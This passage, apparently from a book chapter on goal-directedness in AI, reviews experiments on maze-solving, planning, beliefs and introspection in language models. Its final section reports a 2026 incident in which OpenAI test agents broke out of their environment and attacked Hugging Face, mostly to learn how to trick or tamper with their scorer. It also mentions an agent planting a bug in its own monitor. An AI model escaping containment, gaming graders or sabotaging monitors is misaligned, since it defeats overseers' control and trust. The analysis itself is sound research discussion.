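The coin agent was good at the game, but other systems may fail to reach a goal because they lack the skill. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness separately from skill. They treat goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its capabilities to pursue a goal. For example, a model might average many measurements when its only task is to estimate a block's height, but take one careless measurement when the estimate is a step in building a tower.

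Everitt and colleagues therefore test the steps separately and work out how well the model would do if it used its full ability on the whole task. Suppose the separate tests predict a tower of 90 centimetres, stacking blocks at random gives 60, and the model builds one of 75. The model has achieved half of the predicted improvement over random stacking, so we could score it at 0.5. They found that most of the models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and that encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

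"Willingness" may be too strong a word, because a model might manage each step separately but lose track when combining them, which would be a lack of skill. A high score also shows only that the model's behaviour serves the goal stated in the prompt, not how the model represents that goal internally.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and inner states of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a maze, and it had to move one square at a time to a marked goal square. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares a side, with six different wall densities. The researchers made ten mazes of each kind and ran ten attempts at each.

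About 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest, which could be purely a matter of skill. So the researchers mirrored the mazes, rotated them 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect. A model that had only learned to move right would have done badly when the start and the goal were swapped.

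Another test changed what an action led to. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of attempts. This pattern would be expected if the model fetched the key mainly as a means to the goal. The experiment resembles the causal test for agents.

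The remaining 17% are harder to explain that way. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two thirds of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in a game with keys and chests, where agents trained with too few keys kept collecting them when they had more than they could use.

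### Maps and plans inside networks

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a representation of the maze inside the model. They used *probes*, small programs trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares as wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. It tended to mark several squares around the goal's true position as the goal, but its best prediction was on average less than two squares away.

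The researchers could then check whether a wrong move made sense given what the model seemed to represent. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map the probe had recovered. They infer that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from the lack of a goal. This is plausible, but an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves right by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (about 87% against 82.5%).

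Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here, because a path towards a goal often includes several steps in the same direction. After the model had written out its reasoning, its next move became easier to predict, but moves further ahead became harder.

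None of this shows that the model used the information. To check, the researchers ran the model on a maze in which the goal or the model's position had moved, and copied the resulting activity into a run on the original maze. Copying a single layer at the places where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced all the layers together, and only at the words describing the maze or just before the answer. The model may store the information in so many places that changing one has no effect, or the probes may have found information that it doesn't use to choose a move.

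A map with the goal marked on it also doesn't show that a system has that goal, since a system can represent a goal without having it, as Scientist AI would. The better evidence that GPT-OSS represented a goal is that moving the goal square or removing the door changed its behaviour.

Two other studies have come closer to finding a plan and changing it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examined a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The researchers' probes could detect well in advance which way the network was going to push each box. By altering the activity the probes had identified, the researchers could make the network form a different plan and carry it out.

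Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found planning on a smaller scale in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, activity representing "rabbit" appeared inside it, and the line led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity representing "green", the line ended in "green".

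The inner state for "rabbit" fits the definition of a represented goal fairly well, since it stood for an ending and helped to select the words that led there. The goal was very modest, confined to one line of verse, but it shows that a network whose basic training is to predict the next word can also select words because they lead to a particular ending.

### The branch the model rejected

Dai's robot compares firing with not firing. A network might also compare its options before it chooses. If it does, some trace of the rejected option should be present just before it answers. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for such a trace in Gemma-4-31B-it, a language model from Google. Each problem listed the rules for which state led to which. Two opening actions, A and B, began separate branches that ended in different rewards, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better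 action.

The experiment shows how easily a probe can give a misleading positive result. Sion originally meant to read the last state of the rejected branch, but that state always carried the lowest reward printed in the problem, so a program could pick it out without following any path. He instead had the probe identify the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. The probe scored only if it was right about both problems in a pair that differed only in the rejected branch. Guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

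Sion fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 293 new pairs. The probe got 2.0% of them right. A simple program that used features of the text and the model's answer, but no data from inside the model, got 19.5% right.

Improved probes reached about 69% on the development problems, but Sion found a flaw in the task. There were only two states at that depth, one on each branch, so a probe that could identify the chosen state could find the other by elimination. A program that did this scored 82%. The improved probes' success therefore didn't show that they had read anything about the rejected branch.

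He then designed pairs in which the rejected branch split in two, with one path leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. These paths were swapped between the two members of a pair, while the chosen branch and the model's internal representations of the two candidates stayed the same. A program given only the choice and those representations had to give the same answer for both members, so it could be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than half. The same instrument identified the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, 88.6% of the time, so the result on the pairs wasn't simply due to an instrument that couldn't detect anything.

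Accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70% when the rules that differed came earlier in the text, but in that version the representations of the candidates could also differ. Sion concludes that his results don't show whether the model simulates possible futures. He didn't test whether any such information affects its choices.

Even a clear negative result would not have shown that the model lacked a goal, because the model could have found the highest reward and traced the rules back to A or B without following the other branch. People do this when they solve a printed maze by starting at the exit.

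### Beliefs that guide answers

A system that represents a goal also needs some representation of how things are. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested for this in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They tested for one of the possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed in 2023, which requires a system to form beliefs, act on them, and revise them by monitoring its own states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues don't claim to have tested for consciousness.

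The researchers gave each model questions along with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. While the model reasoned towards an answer, they copied its internal states into a separate run in which the model had begun a sentence saying it would describe something. If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted that state as carrying the "belief" Paris. They then subtracted the share of states that produced the false answer from the share that produced the true one.

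| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributed to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Told to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Told to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the false answer had far more effect than mentioning it, so the measure reflects more than which words occur in the prompt. Attributing the claim to an encyclopedia moved both models further towards it than attributing it to an anonymous post did. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because telling a model to defer to the user changes what it should answer without giving it evidence about the capital of France. So the measure may reflect what the model is about to say as well as what it takes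 to be true.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers strengthened the state for the answer the model hadn't chosen. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They counted any shift in that direction as a success, even if the model still gave its original answer.

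These experiments provide little evidence about goals, because a machine that only analysed, such as the forecaster in the umbrella example, would pass them too. Giving it better evidence would change its estimate, and rewriting the estimate would change its report. To get evidence of a goal, an experimenter would have to hold the model's estimates constant and change which outcome it favours.

### Knowing one's own states

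Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could monitor these states. They showed a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one of the competing answers had registered inside the model. They didn't explain what the numbers meant. The model then had to label new questions. Gemma was right between 39% and 48% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Llama was right 46% to 54% of the time on factual questions, but did no better than chance on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

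The model might have worked out the labels from the wording of the questions. To check, the researchers kept the wording the same and inserted the state for the false answer into Gemma's activity. On factual questions, the share of "high" ratings Gemma gave that answer rose from 17% to 47%, so the ratings depend partly on what is happening inside the model. It is less clear whether this is monitoring, since a model with "New York" inserted may simply process the question as if the text had emphasised New York. The researchers also say they don't know how the models might use monitoring to revise their beliefs.

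Lindsey asked models about their inner states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes this ability as limited, unreliable and dependent on context.

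In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, much as the patient with an anarchic hand disowns a movement that didn't come from what she had in mind. If he had also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model's answer seems to depend on comparing what it said with its own earlier states, and not only on imitating how people talk. But its explanations deserve little trust, because it invented reasons for a word it hadn't chosen.

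Fenoglio accepts that such results reveal causal links between inner states and reports, but denies that they show the model has made a commitment. He thinks making a commitment requires taking part in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you to account, and no experiment on an isolated system could show that. He concludes that people project agency onto language models. His requirement is reasonable for promises and perhaps for some intentions, but it is much too strong for represented goals, because the rats had such goals when they pressed the lever even though nobody held them to account for it.

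These systems can also have goals or self-knowledge without having both. The maze-solving model didn't have to know that it was heading for the goal square. Probes could find the model's position on the map, but that makes it similar to Robbie the Robot with his label "R". Conversely, a model could report accurately that "New York" was strongly active without having any aim.

### Whose goal it is

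When people say that "the AI" wants to find a cheap flight, it isn't obvious what "the AI" refers to. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, points out that one name and one "I" on a screen can hide a trained network, the process running it, the text it is working on, stored memories, search tools and a scheduler. He is writing about consciousness, but the same question arises about goals. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such a system as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its records and calls it again until the task is done.

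Experiments can help locate a goal. Suppose a harness keeps a file that says "find a flight to Rome for under £200". Engineers swap the network for one made by another company, and the system goes on looking for flights to Rome. If they keep the network and change "Rome" to "Oslo", it looks for flights to Oslo. The destination therefore depends on the file. But the file can't guide anything unless a network treats it as an instruction, so it seems best to say that the whole system has the goal. By contrast, nobody put the attraction to keys in the prompt, and GPT-OSS would probably keep it in any other harness.

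People take on goals when someone else asks them to, as D.F. did when the experimenters asked her to post a card, so a system's goal may be real even if somebody can replace it by editing a sentence. There is more reason to doubt the goal when a detail irrelevant to the task changes the system's behaviour, because the stated goal then explains less of what the system does.

Language models complicate the question because the same network can write as a miser or as a spendthrift, depending on the prompt. If the miser appears only in a story, the network needs to represent his goal but not to have it, just as a novelist can write about a miser without being greedy. But if software lets the miser's words control a bank account, the represented goal determines which payments go out, and a functionalist has little reason to deny that the running system is trying to hoard money.

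Philosophers disagree about where any mind would be in such a case. Khadangi reports that Keeling and Street argue that minds at the level of the character are real. Simon argues that if such a network were conscious, its experience would belong to the underlying computation and not automatically to the character it was playing.

It is harder still to say to whom success or failure would matter. Khadangi proposes that a candidate for experience must be one continuing physical process that inherits the consequences of its own choices and cannot pass them to anything else. In his experiments, a copy of a model's state behaved identically to the original when both received the same random numbers. If someone deletes the flight-finding system halfway through and starts a copy, the copy can go on to find the flight, so the represented goal survives, but it is much less clear that the deletion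 was a loss for any one thing.

### Explaining what agents did

Investigators also use purposes to explain what agents do outside controlled experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the agents' behaviour, written with Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the investigators analysed the agents' written reasoning for why they joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for answers to particular tasks, or for login credentials and shared computing resources.

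This explanation attributes to the agents a goal (passing the test), a belief about an obstacle (the scorer), and a further goal of finding out how to get past it. Represented goals and predictions are enough for this, since the decider with the umbrella already values information for what it can do with it. An agent that kept to such a plan over many steps, and chose later steps to fit it, would also have something close to an intention in Bratman's sense. To fool a scorer about its own work, an agent would need to represent its own outputs. The explanation does not require the agents to feel anything, or to be worse off for failing the test.

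A system that seems to act on a purpose may not have one. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, describes a hypothetical coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may only have been confused or made a mistake, even though the bug looks like scheming. An agent's written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the reasoning affects what the agent does next. But agents learned to write from people, who often reason in terms of purposes, so the text may mention purposes the agent doesn't have. It may also leave out what led to the choice.

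A test in the style of Ward and colleagues would give similar agents a complete description of the scorer beforehand. If the original agents joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, fewer of the informed agents should join. Transcripts of the original attack can't provide this comparison.

The investigators also used AI to read the transcripts. According to *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) that the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". A reader who accepts an agent's account of itself will tend to attribute to it whatever purposes it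 wrote down.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This compares what they did with their assigned purpose but does not establish what goals they had, if any. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Langosco and colleagues could do part of this for the coin agent by retraining it with the coin in different places. An equivalent test for the agents that attacked Hugging Face would be to vary the rewards in training and see which changes stopped them from targeting the scorer.
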